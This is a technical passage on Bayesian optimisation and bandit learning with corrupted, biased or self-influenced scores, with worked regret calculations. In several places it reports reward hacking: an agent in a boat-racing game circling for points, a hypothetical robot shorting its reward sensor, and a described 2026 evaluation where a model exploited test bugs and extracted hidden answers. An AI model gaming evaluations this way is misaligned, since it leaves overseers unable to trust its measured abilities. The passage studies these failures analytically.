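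Their simpler algorithm replaces a reading with zero if its absolute value exceeds a limit that grows over time. For $\alpha = v = 1$, the limit is $t^{1/4}$, which reaches 10 after 10,000 rounds. The confidence width has to grow with this limit, and the regret bound is of order $\gamma_T T^{(2+\alpha)/(2+2\alpha)}$, which is 25,000 at the reference numbers.

The other algorithm, ATA-GP-UCB, approximates the kernel with a finite number of features and estimates the function's component along each direction in feature space. For each direction, it drops only the readings whose contribution is too large, so a high reading that contributes little in one direction can still be kept there. This reduces the bound to order $\gamma_T T^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, or 2,500 for $\alpha = 1$, the same as for GP-UCB with ordinary noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that this is the best possible rate for the squared-exponential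 kernel, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee does not cover an operator who always lowers the readings at 231 degrees, because those readings are wrong on average. A limit on $T_c$ also does not cover heavy-tailed noise. If each reading has a fixed chance of falling outside the flat part, the number of such readings grows in proportion to $T$, far faster than $T^{1/4}$.

### Measurements that visibly fail

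A jammed machine produces no count, and the engineer knows it has jammed. An algorithm designed for hidden errors may handle such known failures badly. Suppose the machine always jams above 250 degrees and the engineer records each jam as −50. The RCGP from the earlier example would assign each of these readings an effective noise variance of about 2,300, so one jam would lower the prediction by only 0.02. The algorithm might return to these temperatures many times before the model reflects the problem.

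Ignoring failed runs has the same drawback. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends floor padding, which records a failed run as the worst valid result so far. *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022) also considers a classifier that predicts which settings will fail. In the comparison the 2026 review describes, floor padding alone improved results faster, and adding the classifier made the search more cautious.

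Iwazaki, Takeno and colleagues (*Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds*, 2023) proved the first regret bound for failures that always occur at the same inputs. Their algorithm, F-GP-UCB, fits the model to successful runs only and excludes a neighbourhood around every failed input. The neighbourhoods shrink over time, so the algorithm can eventually find a small workable region between failures. The theorem requires the best input to lie some distance $\eta$ inside the workable region, but the algorithm does not need the value of $\eta$.

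How long this takes depends on $\eta$. In this example, the temperature range is scaled to length 1, and the radius of the excluded neighbourhoods starts at 0.2 and shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$. If the machine jams at temperatures 10 degrees or more above the best one, $\eta$ is 0.1. The neighbourhoods can then cover the best temperature for at most 16 rounds, and the theorem applies from about 1,170 rounds on. If the jams start 2 degrees above the best temperature, both numbers rise to about 10,000, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the reference problem.

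Failures may also be random, so the same temperature can work one hour and jam the next. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Stochastic Observation Failures* (Iwazaki, Tanabe and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm with sublinear regret for this case. The paper's second algorithm performs better in practice, but it has to be modified to have a guarantee, and that guarantee is slightly weaker.

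## When the measured system influences its own score

Suppose nobody falsifies a reading and every measurement succeeds, but vapour from the hot plastic fogs the lens of the optical counter. At 261 degrees the true share of usable parts is 0.60, but the counter misses the scorch marks and reports 0.97. Repeating the measurement at 261 degrees gives about the same number, because the temperature causes the error. The same problem can arise when developers use Bayesian optimisation to tune the training settings of an AI system. If they keep the settings whose system scores highest on a test, they may select a system that raised its score by exploiting faults in the test.

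Let $f(x)$ be the true value of candidate $x$ and $b(x)$ its influence on its own score. The learner wants high values of $f$ but observes

$$y_t = f(x_t) + b(x_t) + \eta_t.$$

However often the learner measures, it only learns about the score $h = f + b$.

### Influence on the measurement and influence on the world

A candidate may also change the outcome itself. Suppose the machine's heat dries the plastic stored next to it, and dry plastic gives more usable parts. The counter then shows a higher share because more parts really are usable, so this gain belongs in $f$. A recount under a clean lens would still show the gain from the dry plastic but not the one from the fogged lens.

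Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, prove regret bounds for influence on the world. Their setting is performative prediction, in which a predictive model changes the outcomes it predicts. A travel-time forecast, for example, affects which roads drivers take and therefore how long their trips last. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes after the learner deploys model $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the model's loss on outcome $z$. The performative risk is

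$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

and the regret adds up the gap between the risk of each deployed model and the lowest possible risk. The changed outcomes are the ones that count.

Treating this risk as an unknown function of $\theta$ and running GP-UCB on it would waste information. The learner sees the outcomes and knows the loss, so it can calculate the loss any other model would have had on the same outcomes.

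Suppose an app forecasts 20 minutes for a road and the trip takes 35, an error of 15 minutes. If the trip time had stayed the same, a forecast of 30 would have been wrong by 5. Few drivers use the app, so raising the forecast by 10 minutes changes the trip time by at most 0.2 minutes, and the error would have been between 4.8 and 5.2. If a learner recorded only the 15-minute error, and not the trip time, the error for a forecast of 30 could be as low as 4.8 minutes or as high as 25.2, because the original forecast could have been too low or too high.

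In each phase, the algorithm covers the remaining models with a net of test points and deploys those points in random order. After each deployment, it updates its bounds on the risk of every model and drops those that can no longer be the best. It can rule out a model without deploying a similar one. The next phase halves the error tolerance and uses a finer net.

Let $S$ be the most by which the shift in outcomes can change the loss per unit change in $\theta$. The regret is of order

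$$\sqrt T + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,S^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the zooming dimension, which measures how quickly the number of nearly optimal models grows as the net gets finer. It is at most the number of parameters. For a learner that sees only the risk, the corresponding bound has $S + L$ in place of $S$, where $L$ is the most by which the loss can change per unit of $\theta$ when the outcomes stay the same. With $T = 10{,}000$, $d = 2$, $S = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the bounds are 200 and about 1,000. The comparison leaves out a term for the complexity of the loss functions, which can cancel the advantage when the class of models is very rich.

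If the outcomes shift in proportion to $\theta$, the learner estimates the shift by least squares and needs no assumption about how the loss depends on the model. The regret is of order $\sqrt T$. The outcomes shift in this way when, for example, people adjust their data in response to a linear scoring rule and their cost is quadratic in the size of the adjustment.

These theorems assume that outcomes depend only on the current model. Plastic that dries over several days would violate this, because the result at one temperature would depend on the previous days' temperatures. The theorems also assume that the learner sees the real outcomes. If the app recorded trips as shorter than they were, the algorithm would minimise the error on the false times. Even with accurate data, the guarantee is useful only if the loss measures what matters. A forecast of 50 minutes that sends drivers into a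 50-minute jam has no prediction error, even though the drivers are delayed.

### A regular score with the wrong maximum

With the fogged lens, the derivation of the GP-UCB bound still holds, but for $h$ instead of $f$, because the proof uses the objective only through the observations and the norm bound. If $h$ lies in the kernel class, the confidence intervals contain $h$, the regret measured on $h$ is sublinear, and in a long enough run nearly all the points GP-UCB chooses score close to the maximum.

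The kernel class does not exclude such a score. Suppose the true shares at 201, 231 and 261 degrees are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.60, and the scores are 0.88, 0.95 and 0.97. The engineer subtracts 0.80 from each and uses a length scale of 20 degrees. The smallest norm of any function that fits the scores is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the true shares, so the scores fit the engineer's assumptions better than the true shares do. GP-UCB settles on 261 degrees and loses 0.35 in true share per round.

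An influence that begins abruptly is easier to notice. If the lens fogged only above 250 degrees, the score might rise by 0.27 between 250 and 252, far more than the 0.05 that the class with $B = 0.5$ allows. An engineer who measured at both temperatures would know that the counter or the kernel was wrong, but not which. The engineer would have no such evidence if the influence grew gradually with temperature.

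Better performance on the score can mean a larger true loss. Take two candidates whose scores do not affect each other's estimates. Candidate 1 is worth 0.6 and scores 0.6. Candidate 2 is worth 0.4 and scores 0.9. Each round with candidate 1 adds 0.3 to the regret measured on the score, so if that regret is at most $R^h_T$, the learner picks candidate 1 at most $R^h_T/0.3$ times. In every other round it truly loses 0.2. The true regret is therefore at least

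$$0.2\,\Big(T - \frac{R^h_T}{0.3}\Big).$$

With the reference bound for GP-UCB, $R^h_T = 2{,}500$, this is about 330 over 10,000 rounds. With a better algorithm that guarantees $R^h_T = 500$, it rises to about 1,670.

### Identical data, different values

The failure of GP-UCB does not rule out a more cautious algorithm that would do well. But no algorithm can solve the problem from the scores alone. Keep candidate 1 at a value and score of 0.6, and suppose the learner even knows that this score is honest. Candidate 2 scores 0.9, and there are two possibilities:

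- Candidate 2 is worth 0.4 and adds 0.5 to its own score. Each round with candidate 2 then loses 0.2.
- Candidate 2 is worth 0.9 and has no influence on its score. Each round with candidate 1 then loses 0.3.

The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner behaves the same way in both. Let $N$ be the expected number of rounds in which it picks candidate 2. Its expected regret is $0.2N$ if the score is inflated and $0.3(T-N)$ if it is accurate. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $N = 0.6T$, where both are $0.12T$. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner therefore has an expected regret of at least 1,200 in one of the two cases. The worst-case figure is 2,000 for a learner that trusts the score and always picks candidate 2, and 3,000 for one that always picks candidate 1.

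In general, if wrongly accepting a candidate loses $u$ per round and wrongly rejecting it loses $v$, the worst-case loss per round is at least $uv/(u+v)$. This formula does not include the noise level, the kernel or the length of the run. The argument also applies to a learner that reports one candidate at the end. If it reports candidate 2 with probability 0.6, its expected loss is 0.12 in both cases, and any other probability raises the loss in one of them.

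A Bayesian learner starts with a probability $q$ that the score is inflated. It prefers candidate 2 if $0.2q$ is less than $0.3(1-q)$, which means $q$ is below 0.6. Measurements never change $q$, because every reading is equally probable whether or not the score is inflated, so even after 10,000 rounds the choice depends entirely on the initial $q$.

### A no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

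Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a more general result for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. In one of their examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

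In their model, every state $s$ has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The corruption function may differ from state to state but stays fixed over time, like the influence $b(x)$. The agent knows which true rewards and corruption functions are possible but not which ones apply. Its regret counts only true rewards, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret over all possible environments.

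The theorem shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. If the agent can move freely between two states, with possible rewards of 0 and 1, the worst agent loses 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, so every agent loses at least 5,000 in some environment. An agent that ignores the observed rewards and tosses a coin in each round loses exactly 5,000, so no method of learning from these rewards can do better in the worst case.

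Everitt and colleagues prove the theorem by pairing each environment with a mirrored one, in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the scores of 0.6 and 0.9 from the example are the true rewards in the first environment. In the mirrored one, the true rewards are then 0.4 for candidate 1 and 0.1 for candidate 2. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it chooses the same way in both, and its two true rewards add up to 1 in every round. Choosing candidate 1 adds 0.3 to the regret in the first environment, and choosing candidate 2 adds 0.3 to the regret in the mirrored one. Over 10,000 rounds the two regrets therefore add up to 3,000, so at least one of them is 1,500 or more. Applying the same argument to the environment with the largest possible regret gives the theorem.

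Everitt and colleagues work with finitely many states and no kernel, but the mirroring step also works in a kernel class. If the engineer subtracts 0.5 from every share, the mirror image of $f$ is $-f$, which has the same norm. For any score $h$, the influence may be $h - f$ or $h + f$, and the data are the same. The losses of choosing $x_t$ in the two cases add up to

$$\big(\max f - f(x_t)\big) + \big(f(x_t) - \min f\big) = \max f - \min f.$$

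With $B = 0.5$, a function in the class can equal 0.35 at one temperature and $-0.35$ at another far away. Any learner then loses at least 0.35 per round in one of the two cases, or 3,500 in total. Assuming that the true objective is regular does not prevent this loss if the influence is unrestricted.

Everitt and colleagues point out a weakness of the theorem. If every corruption function is possible, the observed rewards have no connection to the true ones, so it is unsurprising that nobody can learn from them. Real counters and tests usually have some connection to the truth. The two-candidate example assumes much more about that connection, since candidate 1's score is accurate and candidate 2 can add only 0.5 to its own, so the unavoidable loss is smaller.

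Everitt and colleagues therefore also examine a much easier problem, in which the number of corrupt states is limited, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Suppose ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. But that state's true reward could be 0.1, while the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent would then lose 0.9 in every round after settling, even though only two states are corrupt. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, the loss per round approaches $1 - 1/n$.

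A Bayesian agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do just as badly. Once it has seen every state, it settles on the one with the highest expected true reward, unless its prior leaves the states exactly tied. Whichever state it settles on, there is an environment with the same observations in which that state has the lowest true reward. This result covers only agents that settle on one state. In the example, an agent that picked one of the ten states at random in every round would lose 0.45 per round on average.

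Everitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call self-observing states, meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Observations from other states therefore cannot contradict a corrupt reward. In Bayesian optimisation, the model also uses scores from similar candidates through the kernel, but these help only if they are more accurate, and the lens is also fogged at 259 degrees.

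### What the earlier guarantees would require

The algorithms for model error and corruption avoid these impossibility results by limiting the influence. The table shows how far the inflated candidate exceeds the limits. It assumes that candidate 2 is worth 0.4 and that the learner measures it 6,000 times in 10,000 rounds. The third column gives the largest limit for which the bound, including the usual term, stays below 10,000 at the reference numbers.

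| Algorithm | Quantity with a limit | Largest useful limit | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-GP-UCB | Error at any one input | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GP-UCB with wider interval | Summed size of all errors | 15 | 3,000 |
| RGP-PE | Summed size of all errors | 76 | 3,000 |
| FC-RCGP-UCB | Number of false readings | 1 | 6,000 |

EC-GP-UCB comes closest to this setting because model error and a candidate's influence on its score are both fixed functions of the input. Bogunovic and Krause's theorem therefore covers influence that depends on the candidate and never ends, as long as it is small everywhere. The inflation of 0.5 appears in the table as 0.25 because adding 0.25 to both true values keeps their order and makes the errors $-0.25$ and $0.25$.

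If no score could be wrong by more than 0.01, a candidate scoring 0.9 would be worth at least 0.89, so it could not be worse than one scoring 0.6. The engineer would need a reason to believe in such a limit, such as a lens that can never hide more than one bad part in a hundred. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that true and observed reward differ only slightly, but decided against it because all their examples violate that assumption. The circling boat, for example, has a high score and a true reward of zero.

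A corruption budget permits large errors but not persistent ones. Suppose there is no noise and the engineer believes that the errors add up to at most 10. After $n$ readings of 0.9, candidate 2 must then be worth at least $0.9 - 10/n$, which exceeds 0.6 from the 34th reading on. If the budget holds, the engineer is right to conclude that candidate 2 is better. But an influence of 0.5 per reading uses up the budget after 20 readings and continues. Repeated measurement protects against an operator who has to stop at some point, but with the fogged lens it only makes the engineer more certain of the wrong value. For the budget to hold, the influence would have to end early or occur rarely. With a budget of 76 over 10,000 rounds, candidate 2 could inflate its score by 0.5 in only 152 of them.

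Learning can still be possible when errors persist. Bogunovic and colleagues report that Kirschner and Krause achieved sublinear regret in 2021 with errors in every round, so that the total error grows in proportion to $T$. In that model, each error has a limited size and cannot depend on the chosen input. For example, a counter might add 0.3 on humid days, whatever the temperature. This makes candidates look better or worse depending on the day but does not systematically favour any of them, whereas the fogged lens always favours the hottest settings.

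A limit on the number of false readings fails for a similar reason. FC-RCGP-UCB allows errors of any size, but the learner adds another false reading each time it picks candidate 2, and the count rises faster when the inflated score is more attractive. The robust model also gives these readings full weight, because 0.9 is an ordinary value and the readings of candidate 2 all agree, so none of them looks like an outlier. The limit could hold if the influence came from a rare event, such as a burst of vapour when the engineer changes the mould.

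StableOpt protects against shifted inputs but not false readings, so it does not help with the fogged lens. But the system's influence does resemble a shift when the system performs better under test than in ordinary use. The learner could then write the objective as $f(x,c)$, where $c$ is either "under test" or "in use", and look for the candidate with the best result under its less favourable condition. StableOpt has a variant for this, but it must be able to measure each candidate under both conditions during the search. If every measurement is a test and the system can detect this, the learner never observes a value for "in use", and can infer one through the kernel only if it already knows how closely the two conditions are related.

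### A current example from AI evaluation

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much a measured system can affect its own score. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On METR's standard test set-up, it had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model so far.

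The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

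METR measured one model on a fixed set of tasks. This was not a Bayesian optimisation experiment, because it did not use a Gaussian process, have a learner choose candidates or measure regret. The data also differ from those in the impossibility argument, because METR detected many of the cheating attempts instead of seeing only the final scores. Cheating that it missed would count as success under all three treatments. METR nevertheless judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading systems, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

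## Conditions that restore a guarantee

No learner can overcome the fogged lens because the same scores fit two different sets of true values. A guarantee becomes possible again if an assumption rules out one of the sets, or if the engineer can take measurements that would differ between them. Researchers have proved results for influences that are limited or the same for every candidate, and for problems in which some measurements are out of the system's reach.

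### A bias shared by all candidates

Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, study a learner who observes

$$y_t = f(x_t) + b_t + \eta_t.$$

The bias $b_t$ may differ in every round and may depend on all earlier inputs and readings, but it is set before the learner chooses $x_t$. One example is the free-electron laser, whose output operators measure with a gas detector. As the signal grows, they have to readjust the detector's amplification, which shifts all later readings. In another example, several learners tune different parts of one system at the same time and see only its total output. If one engineer sets the temperature, another sets the pressure and the two effects add up, each engineer's readings contain a bias from the other's choice.

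Adding 1 to every value of $f$ and subtracting 1 from every $b_t$ leaves the readings unchanged, so no learner can recover the true values. But finding the best candidate requires only the differences between the candidates' values.

Suppose two candidates are worth 0.6 and 0.5, the bias is −3 and there is no noise. The learner tosses a fair coin to decide which one to measure, then doubles the score and reverses its sign if the coin shows tails.

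| Coin | True value of the measured candidate | Score | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 |

The two recorded values average 0.1, the difference between the true values. The bias adds −6 to one and 6 to the other, so it cancels in the average. The same is true of any other bias that does not depend on the coin flip.

The drawback is that the recorded values scatter widely. Each lies 4.9 away from the average, so the learner needs about 9,600 tosses to reduce the standard error to 0.05. If the bias is steady, the learner can easily reduce the scatter by subtracting a number, such as the average of recent scores, from each score. Any number chosen before the toss is allowed, because it acts as one more common bias. In the example, subtracting −2.45 turns both recorded values into 0.1.

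Kirschner and Krause's noise bound for this method is slightly too small because it includes only the bias and the measurement noise. Even without bias, the recorded values in the example would be 1.2 and −1.0, each 1.1 away from their average. The limit on the bias therefore has to apply to $f + b_t$.

Their other method measures both candidates, in random order, and subtracts one score from the other, so a constant bias cancels. If the bias moves from −3 to −3.2 between the two measurements, the difference is 0.3 or −0.1, depending on the order, and the average is again 0.1. Only the change in the bias adds scatter, so the bias may grow without limit. However, each comparison takes two rounds, and both biases must be set before the first of the two measurements.

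### From scores to comparisons

Both methods turn the problem into a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner picks two candidates and observes a noisy version of the difference between their values. Any dueling algorithm that accepts such numerical differences then also works with biased scores. Kirschner and Krause fit a Gaussian process to the differences and choose the comparisons by information-directed sampling, which weighs the expected loss against the expected information. Each round has four steps:

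1. Find the favourite, the candidate with the highest predicted value.
2. Compute $\delta$, the largest loss from using the favourite that is still plausible. For every candidate $z$, also compute an estimated loss $\hat\Delta(z)$ and the information $I(z)$ from comparing $z$ with the favourite.
3. Choose the candidate $z$ and the probability $p$ that minimise
$$\frac{\big((1-p)\,\delta + p\,\hat\Delta(z)\big)^2}{p\,I(z)}.$$
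4. With probability $p$, compare $z$ with the favourite. Otherwise, use the favourite and learn nothing.

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best comparison has an estimated loss of 0.5, the formula gives $p = 0.25$, so the algorithm makes the comparison about one time in four. As the favourite becomes more certain, $\delta$ falls and comparisons become rarer. With $n$ candidates, the computation per round grows in proportion to $n$, compared with on the order of $n^4$ in an earlier version.

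Let $b_{\max}$ be the largest possible bias and $D$ the largest possible change between the two measurements of a pair. Leaving out the norm bound and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

$$(b_{\max}+s)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T \ \text{ (one measurement)}, \qquad (D+s)\,\gamma_T\sqrt T \ \text{ (two measurements)}.$$

At the reference numbers with $s = 1$, the bound with the coin is 3,750 when the bias is up to 0.5 in every round. The total corruption could then reach $C = 5{,}000$, and the corruption term of GP-UCB with the wider interval would be 2.5 million. A bias of 3 raises the bound with the coin to 10,000, which is uninformative. With two measurements per comparison, the bound stays at 2,500 under a constant bias of any size.

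These bounds do not depend on the total size of the bias because the coin toss turns the bias into noise with mean zero. The bias is set before the learner tosses the coin, so the recorded value is equally likely to contain $2b_t$ or $-2b_t$. These errors average out over many rounds, even if the bias never stops. A corruption budget has to cover errors that favour the same candidate every time, which averaging does not remove.

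For a finite set of candidates with a unique best one, Kirschner and Krause also prove a bound of order $\gamma_T^2/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the best candidate and the next. With $\gamma_T = 25$ and a gap of 0.1, this is 6,250, which is worse than the general bound of 2,500 at 10,000 rounds. At a million rounds, the general bound would be 25,000, while this one would still be 6,250 if $\gamma_T$ stayed at 25.

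The paper's first experiment compared its algorithm with linear UCB and two methods designed for biased scores, using linear problems with 20 options. Linear UCB had the lowest regret when there was no bias, but its regret rose sharply when the bias was the previous reading with its sign reversed. When the bias fell by 0.1 every round without limit, only the version with two measurements per comparison did well.

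The second experiment used a two-dimensional test function and Gaussian processes. GP-UCB did about as well as the two-measurement version when the bias came from a simulated recalibration of the measuring device. When the bias drifted without limit, the regret of GP-UCB and of the coin method grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the two-measurement version was unaffected. Widening the confidence interval did not help GP-UCB in these tests. Kirschner and Krause used a fixed confidence width in this experiment because it worked better than the theoretical one, so their theorem does not cover these runs.

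### When the influence can follow the choice

The cancellation fails if the bias depends on which candidate the coin selects. Suppose the bias is −3 when the learner measures the candidate worth 0.6 and −2.8 when it measures the one worth 0.5. The scores are then −2.4 and −2.3, and the recorded values average −0.1, so the worse candidate appears better. The average is always the difference between the scores, so it retains any part of the bias that depends on the candidate. Measuring both candidates has the same weakness.

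The condition suits outside influences, such as humidity or another engineer's choices, much better than influences from the candidate itself. With a fogged lens or a system that raises its own score, the influence is present exactly when the learner measures the candidate, so it doesn't depend on detecting a coin toss.

Even a bias shared by all options is harmful if someone can predict the learner's choice. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis prove this in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (2018), using two options worth 1 and 0. Before each round, an adversary works out which option the learner will choose. If it is the good one, the adversary lowers both options' scores by 1, and otherwise it does nothing. The learner sees a score of 0 in every round, so it makes the same choices whichever option is good. In one of the two cases, it therefore chooses the bad option at least half the time,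 for a regret of at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The argument applies to every learner that makes no random choices, including GP-UCB. If the learner could see both scores in each round, it could subtract one from the other and would not need to randomise.

A bias can also mislead an ordinary linear model without an adversary. In an example from the same paper, the value of an option equals its second feature. In odd rounds both options have features (1, 0), and a bias of 1 raises their scores to 1. In even rounds the options have features (1, 1) and (1, 1/3), and a bias of −1 lowers their scores to 0 and −2/3. Least squares attributes the high scores in odd rounds to the first feature, so it needs a negative weight on the second to fit the low scores in even rounds. The learner therefore chooses the worse option and loses 2/3 in every even round, or about 3,300 over 10,000 rounds.

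Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm, BOSE, avoids this by drawing each option at random and centring its features (subtracting their average under the learner's distribution). In odd rounds the centred features are zero, so the scores from those rounds don't affect the estimate. In even rounds, with equal probabilities, the centred features are $(0, 1/3)$ and $(0, -1/3)$, and the bias cancels as it does with the coin. Kirschner and Krause point out that this estimate is identical to theirs when there are two options.

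For linear rewards with $d$ features, BOSE has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, the same as the best algorithms achieve when there is no bias. In simulations with ten features, it had the highest regret of the five methods when there was no bias. With a bias, its regret hardly changed, while competing methods got much worse. *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2025) continues this line of work.

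Liu and colleagues examine a weaker restriction, under which the adversary must fix its corruption before the learner draws an option but may choose a different amount for each option. They compare it with an adversary that sees the draw. The regret bounds for linear rewards, up to logarithms, are

$$d\sqrt T + dC \ \text{ (draw visible)}, \qquad d\sqrt T + \sqrt d\,C \ \text{ (draw hidden)}.$$

With $d = 25$ and $C = 100$, hiding the draw from the adversary lowers the corruption term from $dC = 2{,}500$ to $\sqrt{d}\,C = 500$, and both rates are the best possible. When the draw is hidden, $C$ sums the largest corruption prepared for any option in each round, as it does for Fast-Slow GP-UCB.

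The learner must choose an option at random in every round to get the lower rate. If an algorithm only fixes how often to measure each option and then follows a schedule, the adversary can predict its choices. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has worst-case regret of at least order $dC$, even when the adversary must commit in advance.

A permanent influence can still do harm when the draw is hidden. An adversary can add 0.5 to the same option's score in every round without knowing the draw. Over 10,000 rounds this uses a budget of 5,000, which puts the bound with the hidden draw above 25,000.

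### Candidates that pay for a higher score

If the influence depends on the candidate, the learner can still succeed when each candidate can raise its score only by a limited total amount. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies this for separate options. In one example, a platform recommends restaurants based on their ratings. Restaurant $i$ wants as many recommendations as possible. Whenever the platform recommends it, it can add to its own rating, for instance by giving discounts, but it cannot change another restaurant's. Its additions sum to at most $B_i$ in absolute value.

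The ordinary UCB algorithm, which knows nothing about the manipulation, has an expected regret of at most

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*}\left[\max\Big\{3B_i,\ \frac{81 s^2\ln T}{\Delta_i}\Big\} + 1 + 3\Delta_i\right],$$

where $i^*$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between its true value and that of option $i$. Take two candidates worth 0.6 and 0.4, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 39 if the worse candidate has a budget of 10, and about 302 if it has a budget of 100. These figures include all constants.

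To see why the loss is proportional to the budget, suppose the total inflation is 10. After $n$ measurements, it raises the candidate's average by $10/n$, which offsets a gap of 0.2 only until $n$ reaches 50. By then, the learner has lost $50 \times 0.2 = 10$, the same as the budget. A smaller gap would keep the candidate ahead for longer, but the learner would lose less in each round.

The result depends on the assumption that nobody can lower the best option's score. Two lowered readings at 231 degrees were enough to make GP-UCB permanently stop choosing the best setting. When a candidate's score is inflated instead, the learner keeps measuring it, and each further reading dilutes the inflation. Feng and colleagues note that if an attacker can lower the best option's score, a budget of order $\ln T$ is enough to make the regret of UCB grow in proportion to $T$.

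Feng and colleagues also prove that against UCB, a candidate's best plan is to spend its whole budget on the first reading, whatever the other candidates do. This holds even though the many early selections it gains dilute the effect while its rivals still have wide confidence intervals. If scores are capped at 1, the candidate should raise every reading to 1 until the budget is gone. When all candidates spend their budgets this early, the regret with a single rival is at least half that rival's budget minus a logarithmic term, so the upper bound has the right order.

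The paper proves similar upper bounds for Thompson sampling and for ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average but sometimes picks at random. In simulations with three options worth 5, 8 and 10, the regret of all three algorithms grew in proportion to the total budget, and Thompson sampling did best. Giving the best option a budget too made little difference.

Bayesian optimisation faces two obstacles. The first is that the bound adds up the budgets of all candidates, so with 1,000 candidates and a budget of 10 each, it is about 30,000 at 10,000 rounds. The second is that a Gaussian process can give some readings negative weights, as in the straight-line fit that predicted $3b - 2a$. Raising one candidate's score can then lower the prediction for the best one, which the theorem's conditions do not allow. An engineer who uses a kernel therefore has to use the algorithms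 for a known budget $C$, which have larger bounds.

Even when corrupting observations costs money, the total corruption may have no limit. Suppose a restaurant earns 5 from each visit and must spend 2 on discounts to raise its rating by the 0.2 it needs to stay ahead. It profits by 3 on every visit, so it can continue indefinitely, and the platform loses 0.2 per round. The restaurant will stop only if inflating its rating costs more than a visit earns, or if it runs out of money. A program that exploits a fault in a test may be able to do so again with no extra effort.

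### An influence that is small where it matters

A permanent influence can also be harmless if no candidate gains more from it than it lacks in true value. Suppose the best candidate scores its true value, and every other candidate's influence is at most a share $\rho < 1$ of its shortfall $\Delta(x) = f(x^*) - f(x)$. Here $\rho$ is a ratio, not the perturbation radius of StableOpt. The score of $x$ is then below the best score by at least $(1-\rho)\Delta(x)$, so the ranking still has the right candidate at the top. If the score function lies in the kernel class, the ordinary GP-UCB guarantee carries over:

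$$R_T \le \frac{R^h_T}{1-\rho},$$

where $R^h_T$ is the regret measured on the scores. With the reference bound of 2,500, $\rho = 0.5$ gives 5,000. The learner does not need to know $\rho$.

Liu and colleagues study the corresponding condition for linear models, where the model error at each option is proportional to the option's shortfall. They show how any algorithm that tolerates corruption can handle such errors, and give a special algorithm with the best possible rate. The condition removes the loss proportional to $T$ that the ordinary analysis of misspecification allows.

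The fogged lens narrowly violates the condition. At 261 degrees, the true share is 0.35 below the best, and the lens adds 0.37. If the lens added 0.30, 231 degrees would still have the highest score. The engineer could not confirm this from the scores alone.

A limit on the number of inflated scores can also restore a guarantee. Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. Suppose 100 candidates score above 0.8 and at most 5 of those scores are inflated. A random choice among the 100 then has at least a 95% chance of being truly worth more than 0.8, so its expected value is above 0.76, whereas the highest-scoring candidate might be worth nothing. But if only 6 candidates score above 0.8, the same limit guarantees only one score that isn't inflated, so the method needs high values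 to be much more common than inflated scores.

### Candidates that hold back value

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) assumes a different incentive. Each option is a contractor or an investor who earns a private reward when the learner selects it, passes on part of it and keeps the rest. No option inflates its score, and the learner observes the reward it actually receives, but that reward may be too small because the options keep too much.

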